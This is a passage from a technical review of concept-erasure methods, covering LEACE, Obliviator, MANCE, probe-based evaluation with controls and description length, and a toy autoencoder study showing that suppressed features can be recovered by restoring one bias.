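Here d is the number of coordinates, n is the number of fitting examples and p is the share that have the concept. The formula assumes roughly normal classes and a strong original signal. Once the signal is strong, its exact strength makes no difference, because the remainder comes from errors in estimating the direction to erase. With 768 coordinates and equally common classes, the formula gives 0.65 for 10,000 examples and 0.55 for 93,000, about the number used for each CelebA fit. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted LEACE on only 120 examples with more than a thousand coordinates each, which is probably a large part of why their probes stayed well above chance.

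### Kernel methods

One way to catch products is to add them to the representation before erasing. Kernel methods do this by mapping x to a much longer list of non-linear features, φ(x), and applying a linear eraser to that list. The kernel function computes the similarity between two inputs' lists without writing the lists out.

For the product example, a simple choice is φ(a, b) = (a, b, ab). A linear eraser sets the third feature to zero because that feature predicts the concept, leaving (a, b, 0). No linear reader of these three features can now predict number, but a nonlinear reader can still recover it by multiplying the first two.

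In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) object that kernel versions of earlier linear erasers guard only against linear readers of the chosen features, and would ensure independence only if the feature map φ made the data approximately normal. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues built a kernel version of R-LACE in 2022. It could defeat the kernel classifier it trained against, but He and colleagues list it among methods whose protection doesn't transfer to other readers trained to recover the concept. So even when a kernel eraser succeeds, its guarantee covers only one family of readers, and a non-linear reader outside that family may still recover the concept.

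### Erasers that aim for independence

Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' own method, tests for dependence of any form using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the concept. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the concept are independent. In the product example, a and b each have zero covariance with Z, but their product ab doesn't, so HSIC is above zero.

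Each round of Obliviator has two stages. First, it trains a neural network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept while keeping the output's HSIC with the original representation high. If labels for a useful task are available, the encoder can also be trained to preserve information about them. Second, Obliviator looks for functions of the output that make the useful information more prominent without doing the same for the concept, and passes these to the next round's encoder.

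An HSIC of zero in the whole population would prove complete removal. But Obliviator's training lowers an estimate of HSIC from a finite sample, and that estimate doesn't reach exactly zero. So the evidence that Obliviator removes a concept is that non-linear classifiers failed to recover it.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) also uses HSIC to erase the concept, but preserves other information differently. An encoder turns a representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the original from the code and the true concept label. Since the decoder is given the label, the code doesn't need to contain the concept. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a weighted HSIC between the code and the concept.

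They compared the two methods on BERT's vectors for the same kind of biographies, using neural networks with five hidden layers as readers:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 99.4% | 80.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder–decoder, without profession labels | about 56% | about 74% |
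| Always guess the most common label | 53.7% | about 30% |

Profession accuracy fell by 20 points or more under Obliviator, although a competing team reported these figures. Simai and colleagues trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

They also prove a theorem about how much information the code keeps, but it doesn't show that training removes the concept, because it assumes that the code is independent of the concept. It also assumes that the decoder reconstructs the original perfectly and that the concept is independent of all the other content of the representation. Under these conditions, the code keeps as much information about the original as any concept-free code can. The biographies violate the last assumption because profession and gender are associated in them. Simai and colleagues simulated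 such violations and found that prediction of the concept stayed at chance while the code gradually lost the content associated with the concept.

To check independence on real data, they ran a permutation test on held-out codes. The test shuffles the concept labels 500 times and checks whether the HSIC with the true labels is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. They repeated it on 20 separate samples at each of three sample sizes, with a significance level of 5%, so about one false alarm in 20 is normal. On one of two sets of tweets, where the concept was a race label based on dialect, the test rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000, 4 of the samples of 2,000 and 13 of the samples of 5,000. On the other set, it rejected independence in 0, 4 and 10 samples. For BERT's unedited vectors, it rejected independence in every sample.

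The codes therefore still contained some information about the concept, but too little to detect with a small sample. On the first set of tweets, other classifiers also did better than the 50.1% expected from guessing. A neural network with four hidden layers reached 52.9%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3%. In this report's terms, the edit strongly suppressed the information but did not completely remove it.

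MANCE takes aim at one probe at a time. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the assumption that natural representations occupy only a small, structured part of the available space, and that edits which stay there do less damage. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest at each representation.
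2. Look up the nearest unedited representations, and keep only the part of that direction along which they vary.
3. Reduce the representation's component along the resulting direction, by no more than a small fraction of the distance to those neighbours.

MANCE trains a new probe from scratch every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. One variant runs LEACE first. Another, MANCE++, also removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most, to address classes with equal means but unequal spreads.

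Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. Of these, 39 pair one of 13 language models with one of three concepts, and 80 pair one of 40 CelebA attributes with one of two ways of judging damage to other concepts. They report that adding MANCE to earlier methods consistently lowered what probes could recover, and that MANCE++ beat Obliviator under the same limits on lost accuracy for other concepts. MANCE also keeps the number of coordinates unchanged, so one can put the edited vector back into the model, which isn't always possible with Obliviator. But the evidence for removal is again that probes failed. Starting with LEACE doesn't make its proof apply to the final result, because the later steps move each representation in its own direction and may make the class means unequal again.

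### The minimum cost of perfect erasure

If a method did achieve complete removal, how much would it have to destroy? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a bound. An edit that sees only the representation X satisfies

I(X′;X) = I(X′;Z) + I(X′;X | Z)

The left side is the information that the edited version keeps about the original. Complete removal makes the first term on the right zero. The second can't exceed H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the representation that remains when one already knows the concept. So

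I(X′;X) ≤ H(X|Z)

Take eight equally likely representations, four for singular nouns and four for plural ones. The original holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and H(X|Z) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An edit can reach this limit by pairing each singular representation with a different plural one and giving both the same output. It then loses exactly one bit, the one that identifies number. An edit that kept more than 2 bits would reveal at least the excess about number, so one that kept 2.5 bits would reveal at least half a bit.

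This proof covers every possible reader, so it doesn't depend on an attack. It assumes that the number of possible representations is finite and that no representation occurs with more than one value of the concept. A fixed vocabulary of word vectors fits the first assumption. Nobody knows the distribution that the edit would have to match for sentences that a network hasn't seen. The bound also counts bits regardless of their use, so the lost bit may be one that a later task needs.

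### Leakage within task groups

Even after a concept is completely removed, someone with other information can sometimes recover it. In the product example, deleting b leaves only a, which is independent of the concept Z because plural and singular are equally likely whether a is +1 or −1. But anyone who learns b from another source can multiply it by a and recover Z with certainty.

He and colleagues studied this problem for hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images. The permitted task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of those with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore guess who has a tube, with an AUROC of 0.886. The authors are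 concerned with *conditional leakage*, which is what the representation reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does, so they don't count this guess as leakage.

They prove that no edit can remove the tube's linear signal both overall and within each diagnosis group while keeping a linear signal for pneumothorax. Suppose a linear score averages g₁ for patients with pneumothorax and g₀ for those without, and within each of these groups a tube makes no difference to the average. Its averages by tube status are then

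with a tube: g₀ + 0.88(g₁ − g₀)
without a tube: g₀ + 0.11(g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness over all patients requires these to be equal, which is possible only if g₁ = g₀, meaning that the average score is the same with and without pneumothorax. A similar argument applies to complete removal. If a representation is independent of the tube but still informative about pneumothorax, it must contain information about the tube within at least one diagnosis group.

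He and colleagues therefore also tested TC-LEACE, a version of the formula that equalizes the means within each diagnosis group and lets the overall means differ. These are the AUROCs on new patients for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| What the reader predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
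| Tube, within diagnosis groups, linear reader | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker using only the representation scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from using only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still use the representation to tell fairly well who had a tube, so it would be wrong to conclude from the two scores that the representation added nothing. TC-LEACE hardly changed how well the attacker could do this, but it preserved much more of the linear signal for pneumothorax than LEACE did.

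Some of the linear leakage in the table comes from fitting the eraser on other patients. When He and colleagues fitted it on the same representations they released, a linear attacker still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The proof predicts this gap. However, the medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and only about 170 of the X-rays show a tube without pneumothorax. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated, conditional leakage was just as persistent, but TC-LEACE's advantage in preserving the task was small and wasn't significant in the planned test.

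One method made the leak worse. For RAD-DINO, it raised a neural network's AUROC within diagnosis groups from 0.877 to 0.944. The method subtracts from each representation the part that a regression predicts from the patient's true tube status, so it moves patients with and without a tube by different amounts. EleutherAI's warning about edits that use each input's true label applies here too, because the shift can mark which patients had a tube.

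## When does a probe's failure show that information is gone?

For most of the non-linear erasers, the main evidence of removal is that newly trained classifiers failed to recover the concept. What such a failure proves depends on when the tester trained the classifier, what data they used, and how weak a signal the classifier could have detected.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, encountered this problem with tweets. They deleted the emoji from each tweet and trained a network to predict whether those emoji were positive or negative. At the same time, they trained an adversary, a small classifier, to predict the writer's race from the network's representation. The dataset's race labels are inferred from dialect and location. Each training step improved the adversary and changed the network to make the adversary do worse. Half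 of the tweets came from each of two racial groups, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%.

They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its representations, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. It reached 56.0% accuracy on a test set of 10,000 tweets. The standard error is about half a percentage point, so this result is far above what chance would produce. Accuracy was 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

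The same thing happened with other attributes, and with a network trained to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user:

| Network's task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

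Adversarial training weakened the signal, but the adversary's own score, near 50% in every case, greatly overstated the effect. When Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on 90% of the network's own training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that the network kept adapting to the adversary's current weights, so a score near chance showed only that those weights had stopped working. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment network to 54.8%, but using larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, didn't lower it at all.

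### Frozen and fresh probes

A frozen probe tests only whether an old way of reading the concept still works. The adversary's score has the same weakness, even though its weights kept changing. Removal means that no probe in a given family can learn to read the concept from the edited representations. Only a fresh probe tests this directly, because it is trained on those representations.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a representation stores the label y twice, as (y, y). A probe that uses only the first number fails once an edit sets that number to zero. A fresh probe trained on (0, y) uses the second number and predicts y as accurately as before.

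Trained networks behave much the same way. Jiang studied small networks with 128 numbers per layer on tasks such as parity, tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones. He deleted the direction that a linear probe had found, then trained a new probe. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. He then repeated the deletion, as INLP does, up to 100 times. In one type of network, a new probe still got parity right 86% of the time on average after 100 of the 128 directions were deleted.

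A fresh probe can also fail while the information is still there. In one of the parity runs, a fresh linear probe's accuracy fell to 51.4% after 23 deletions in the last layer, yet the network still solved the task without the deleted directions. The edited layer must still have encoded parity, either non-linearly or in a linear form that the probe's training missed.

### How powerful should the probe be?

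That run supports using non-linear probes, but researchers disagree about them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) sets out both positions. A network that classifies its inputs has to make the classes linearly separable by its last layer, so a linear probe suits that layer. The classes don't have to be linearly separable in earlier layers, and a non-linear probe is more like the part of the network that reads those layers. Critics worry that a powerful probe with enough data can learn the task by itself, so its accuracy reflects the probe more than the representation.

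Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag every time the word occurred. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorizing its tag.

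| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real tags, but the largest is also very good at memorizing. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that score much higher on the real tags than on memorization.

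This advice can backfire in erasure tests. Hewitt and Liang wanted to avoid crediting a representation with structure that the probe had learned by itself, but in an erasure test the more serious mistake is to miss information that remains. A tester who picks the weaker probe for its larger gap is more likely to make that mistake. Even a probe that succeeds by memorizing words may have detected remaining information. If an edited representation still identifies the word "keys", an outsider can use it to infer that the noun is plural.

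To find out whether grammatical number survives separately from word identity, an interpretability researcher can test the probe only on words that were absent from its training data. The probe can't use memorized tags for these words, so any success must come from something that plural nouns have in common.

Random-label accuracy seems to depend on the representation as well as the probe, since the probe can't look up a word's random tag unless the representation identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This control task ranked it as the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether random labels measure the probe alone.

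Control labels are most useful when they match a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state within a language model would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the model's chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC averaged 0.284 higher than the control's for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes were using more than position. An erasure test could similarly shuffle labels among texts with the same topic, sentence length or author.

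### Counting the effort of reading

A probe's final accuracy also hides how hard it was to reach. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full cost. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

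L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 10,000 nouns, half of them plural. Sending their labels without using the representations takes 10,000 bits. If a probe needs 1,000 examples to learn grammatical number and each later label takes 0.2 bits, the total is 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.2 = 2,800 bits. If an edit makes the probe need 5,000 examples to reach the same accuracy and the same 0.2 bits per label, the total rises to 5,000 + 5,000 × 0.2 = 6,000 bits.

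Voita and Titov found that a probe with two hidden layers, applied to the bottom layer of ELMo, scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Judging by accuracy, the random tags seemed easier to extract, but they were harder by code length, needing 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real tags. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings for this layer, while ranking them by code length never did.

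A description length below the labels' entropy is good evidence that information remains, because the average saving can't exceed the mutual information between the representation and the labels. A longer description length is weaker evidence of removal, because shrinking a signal slows training and so lengthens the code, even when the edit is reversible. A code that gives no saving is therefore no better evidence of removal than any other failed probe.

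### Separate data for the eraser, the probe and the test

A probe can also fail because it was trained on the same data used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the class means equal in the sample it is fitted on, so a linear probe trained on that sample scores at chance even on new representations, however much of the concept remains in them.

It is no better to split the eraser's sample into one half for training the probe and another for testing it. The eraser makes the class means equal over the whole sample, so if plurals average slightly higher than singulars along some direction in one half, they average slightly lower in the other. The probe therefore learns a difference that is reversed in the test half. For normally distributed classes with the same covariance, 768 coordinates and 10,000 examples in total, a rough calculation puts the probe's accuracy at about 39%, which a tester could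 mistake for a sign of unusually thorough erasure.

Elazar and Goldberg count scores below 50% as leakage, because reversing every answer turns 43% into 57%. That is reasonable for independent test data, but here the low score comes from the split, and reversing the answers wouldn't help on new representations.

The safest arrangement uses separate examples to fit the eraser, train the probe, choose its settings and run the final test. These groups also shouldn't share anything that could identify an example, such as who wrote it. Elazar and Goldberg took their gender and age labels from a dataset of 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. If tweets by the same person are in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognize the person instead of the gender.

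### What counts as chance?

Chance accuracy is 50% only if there are two equally common classes. If 70% of subjects are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" is 70% accurate. With several classes or an uneven split, one can compare the probe's log loss with that of the best constant prediction, which is the comparison that defines linear guardedness.

The test set's size limits what a score near chance can rule out. With 400 examples and two balanced classes, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 45% to 55%. With 10,000 examples, the range narrows to about 49% to 51%. Reporting that range is more accurate than writing that the probe "found nothing".

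Even a narrow range describes only the probe that the tester trained, which may be much worse than the best one in its family. Suppose the class means in an edited representation are D standard deviations apart, measured along the best direction for separating them. With d coordinates and n training examples, a linear probe that has to estimate this direction can expect an accuracy of roughly

Φ( (D/2) · D / √(D² + 4d/n) )

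again for equally common normal classes with the same covariance, which the formula treats as known. For D = 0.25, the ideal linear probe gets 55%. In 768 dimensions, a trained one does worse:

| Training examples | Expected accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.7% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 100,000 | 54.1% |
| Unlimited | 55.0% |

After training on 1,000 examples, the probe is so close to 50% that most tests would simply report chance.

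A positive control shows whether a probe could have found a weak signal. The tester picks half of the edited representations at random and adds a small shift along some direction, sized so that an ideal probe could identify the shifted half with 55% accuracy. The tester then trains the same probe on this task, with the same amount of data and the same settings. If it can't identify the shifted half, its failure on the real concept doesn't rule out a remaining signal of that size. This shift tests only for linear signals, so a tester who makes claims about non-linear probes should also plant a non-linear signal, such as one based on the product of two coordinates.

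A negative control applies the same procedure to representations that never held the concept. A simple choice is to give each example a random label after the network has run, because the representations can't contain that label. If a probe consistently beats chance on new examples, scoring 54% for instance, the procedure is leaking information about the labels. Perhaps the same examples occur in both the training and test sets, or the tester tried 50 probes and reported the one with the best test score. If authors or documents recur in the data, the tester should draw one random label for each author or document, so that the control can also reveal leaks caused by that recurrence.

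An untrained network is often not a valid negative control. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the trained network. The word vectors already held most of the information, and the random layers passed it on.

An erasure test needs a positive control because a probe that is too weak to find anything makes every eraser look successful. It also needs a negative control, since a leak in the procedure can make a successful eraser look like a failure.

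### Completeness scores for edits to BERT

The most direct probe-based comparison of erasure methods uses frozen probes. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied subject–verb agreement in BERT, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [hidden verb] the door". They edited the representation at the hidden verb's position to change or erase the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The number of the nearer noun, "keys", should have stayed the same.

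They trained two sets of probes on separate data, one to guide the edits and the other, the validation probes, to evaluate the results. They balanced the validation probes' training data so that the grammatical number of the subject was independent of that of the nearer noun, which kept a probe for one from relying on the other. Before any edit, the validation probes in the final layer identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the nearer noun's with 88.4%.

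*Completeness* measures how close the validation probe's predicted probabilities, P̂, come to a target, P\*. For an edit meant to change the subject to another number, the target is 100% for the new number, and

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P\*)

For an edit meant to erase number, the target is an equal probability for each of the k possible values, and

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(P̂, P\*)

Here δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The factor k/(k − 1) scales the score to run from 0 to 1. With two values, the score becomes 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the predicted probability of "plural".

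*Selectivity* compares a probe's predictions for the untargeted noun before the edit, P, and after it, P̂:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂, P)/m

where m is the largest distance possible from P. (This is unrelated to the gap that Hewitt and Liang call selectivity.) Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity into a reliability score, their harmonic mean, and report each method at the setting where reliability was highest. In the final layer, the results were:

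| Edit | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Change number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Change number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Change number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Change number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erase number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Erase number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack make small changes to the representation until a non-linear probe predicts the other number. AlterRep starts with INLP's directions w. It deletes the representation's components along them, as INLP does, and then adds new ones that point towards the number it wants to encode:

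h′ = h_INLP ± α Σ |w·h| w

The sign is plus for plural and minus for singular, and α sets the strength. Canby and colleagues conclude that edits that change a concept are far more reliable than edits that erase it.

These scores don't measure how much information each edit removed. A completeness of 0.33 means that after INLP, the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average, whether or not that was correct. If an edit moved every noun to a single point where the frozen probe gave plural a probability of 83%, it would score 0.34 despite having removed all information about number. An edit can also score high when the information is still there. In the earlier example of two classes whose signal shrinks by 99%, the old probe's predictions would all move close to 50%, for a completeness of about 0.96, while a fresh probe would still be 97.7% accurate.

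Canby and colleagues froze the validation probes because they wanted to know what BERT relies on, and BERT is not retrained after an edit. They acknowledge that the probes should be trained on edited representations if the goal is to protect an attribute from outsiders. They also note a possible distribution shift. English subjects are always singular or plural, so a representation with number erased may be unlike anything in the validation probe's training data. They suspect that this shift explains the low scores more than any flaw in INLP or R-LACE does. If so, the scores of 0.33 and 0.30 partly measure how a non-linear probe behaves on unfamiliar input.

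AlterRep's perfect completeness score is not evidence of removal either. If an edit turns every singular into a plural and every plural into a singular, the frozen probe predicts the opposite label each time, so completeness is 1. But a fresh probe trained on the edited representations with the original labels would learn the reversed code and recover every label.

AlterRep keeps everything that INLP leaves behind and adds information only along the directions that INLP deletes. Deleting those directions again therefore gives exactly INLP's output. So when both methods use the same directions, a fresh probe can recover at least as much about the subject's original number after AlterRep, which has a completeness of 1.00, as after INLP.

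## What does a small network with known contents show?

In BERT, nobody knows independently what an edited representation still contains, so a tester can only check one probe against another. *Hidden not Deleted*, by Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, avoids this problem by using a network small enough to trace. Its inputs are synthetic, so the researchers know which features each input contains and how much each feature adds to every number inside the network.

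### Sixteen features in four numbers

The network is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a smaller layer. An input x is a list of 16 feature values. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. A present feature has a value between 0.2 and 1, and an absent one has the value 0. The encoder E turns the list into a representation h of four numbers, from which the decoder U reconstructs all 16 values:

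h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b holds one constant, called a bias, for each output. Samanta and colleagues pick two features, A and B, and train the network to stop outputting B. Feature B adds x_B·e_B to the representation, where x_B is its value and e_B is its column of E. The length of e_B therefore directly measures B's contribution.

Four dimensions have room for only four directions at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works when the features rarely occur together and a non-linear step filters out the interference. As they made the features rarer, the first overlaps to appear were pairs of features pointing in opposite directions.

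*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two features, A and B, are each 0 or 1 and are stored in a single number, h = A − B. ReLU(h) recovers A and ReLU(−h) recovers B, except when both are present, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. If each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, both are present in 1%, and each readout explains 89% of its feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are, because A and B contribute equally to h.

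In their main experiments, Samanta and colleagues imposed an opposed pair by fixing e_B = −e_A, both of length 0.2. They also trained 1,200 networks with free encoders to see how often such pairs form by themselves. Nearly opposed pairs formed in 13 of 240 networks when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together.

It is less clear how often two unrelated concepts share an axis in large models. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many pairs of opposed directions in Gemma 2 and GPT-2 using sparse autoencoders, which describe each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. But these autoencoders can't give a direction a negative weight, so an opposed pair may be the positive and negative parts of a single quantity, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues.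 Sparse autoencoders can also make the opposite error. In the toy network of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), one assigned a single direction to two separate, opposed features.

### Why no linear edit can remove B alone

In an opposed pair, A's direction is −e_B. A linear edit that removes B's contribution must send e_B to zero, which means it also sends −e_B to zero. So no linear edit of the representation can remove B's contribution and keep A's.

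If the two directions aren't exactly opposed, a linear edit can separate them at a price. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out B leaves A with a share 1 − ρ² of its squared length. Another linear map can delete B and leave A untouched, but Samanta and colleagues prove that it must magnify some representations by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

This is 1.15 for ρ = −0.5, 2.3 for ρ = −0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = −0.99.

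They compared several edits on 30 networks with opposed pairs:

| Change to the network | AUROC for B at the output | Mean squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE, fitted to B | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Multiply B's output by 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Train B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

After projection or LEACE, the network reconstructed A no better than a network that always outputs zero for A, which would have an expected error of about 0.041. This is compatible with LEACE's guarantee, which covers linear predictions of B but does not cover the preservation of A.

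Unlearning one topic also seems to do more damage to others in language models when the topics share representations. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, using a technique that separated biology from other topics to different degrees. They then applied three methods for unlearning biology. For the same increase in loss on biology, the most separated models suffered about a quarter as much damage on other topics under two of the methods. Under the third, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller, and the standard errors overlapped. The training technique may also have changed other properties of the models, and these losses can't show whether the models still contained the biology.

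### Silencing B's output

Training B's output towards zero left A alone because Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and each output has its own decoder weights. They added a penalty on the square of B's output to the usual reconstruction loss. For an input in which B has the value t and the network outputs y, the part of the loss that involves B is

(y − t)²/16 + y²

The first term is divided by 16 because the reconstruction loss averages over 16 outputs. The sum is smallest at y = t/17, so the ideal solution to this training problem is a partial edit with a suppression strength of 16/17, or about 0.94. This edit makes B's output small but leaves the AUROC at 0.853, as the table shows.

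Actual training overshot this solution, pushing B's score, the number that enters the ReLU, below zero for almost every input, so the output was nearly always exactly zero. Across 100 networks with opposed pairs, the average AUROC fell to 0.505. If the score is negative for every input, small changes to the weights don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and training can stall even though t/17 would give a lower loss.

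The encoder never changed, so the representation still holds everything it held before. The setup guarantees that this is output masking, so the experiment is useful for showing which changes bring B back and which only appear to.

### Restoring one bias

In each of the 100 networks, Samanta and colleagues replaced a single number, B's bias, with the value they had saved after the original training. The average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

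In the separate group of 30 networks, restoring the bias from immediately before suppression raised the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.820. Restoring B's decoder weights without the bias raised it only to 0.557. Restoring both returned it to 0.853, as it must when the encoder is frozen.

The bias matters so much because B still raised its own score in all 100 networks. Suppose, for illustration, that B adds 0.5 to the score at full strength, A subtracts 0.5, and suppression has moved the bias from 0 to −0.8:

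| Input | Score after suppression | Output after suppression | Output with the bias restored | Absolute value of the suppressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Nothing | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A only | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

The suppressed scores are still in the right order, but the ReLU sets them all to zero. Restoring the bias raises the score for B back above zero.

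Samanta and colleagues also tried making the output respond by replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, as shown in the last column. On inputs that contained B, the mean squared error fell from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as low as the 0.223 reached by restoring the bias. A tester who used only those inputs would have rated the two changes about equally successful.

The absolute value and the restored bias differ on inputs without B, where their errors were 0.912 and 0.0014, respectively. With the absolute value, the output increased mostly when B was absent. The AUROC was 0.159, and in all 100 networks every input containing only A scored above every input containing only B.

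An AUROC of 0.159 is also far from chance. Reversing the ranking would give 0.841, which is roughly how well the clipped score orders the inputs.

The absolute value is sometimes the right readout. *One axis and two features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small text classifier in which the sign of one component indicates whether a text mentions food, and a value close to zero indicates that it mentions a country. A linear probe for countries had an AUROC of 0.487, and a non-linear probe had one of 0.987. The square of that component alone had an AUROC of 0.976.

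Even with the bias restored, the toy network often failed to recover B. The AUROC was 0.946 when inputs contained only A or only B, but 0.840 when B appeared among unrelated features. When A and B were both present, the error on B was 0.375, not far below the roughly 0.41 expected from always outputting zero. Some of this loss is permanent because the encoder discarded the information before B was suppressed. For example, if A is 0.6 and B is 0.3, the pair adds the same amount to the representation as A alone at 0.3, so no reader can get B right in both cases.

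Recovery doesn't depend on the opposed pair. In another 100 networks, where e_A and e_B were at right angles, restoring the bias gave an average AUROC of 0.811. It does depend on the network's design:

| Network, 30 of each | Before suppression | After suppression | Bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output, opposed pair | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| GELU output, opposed pair | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
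| Extra trainable layer, opposed pair | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Encoder learned freely | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |

GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that doesn't set negative values to zero. In the GELU networks, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output ranked inputs almost as well as before. In the networks with an extra layer, suppression also changed that layer, so restoring both the bias and B's output weights reached only 0.688.

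### When the encoder can change

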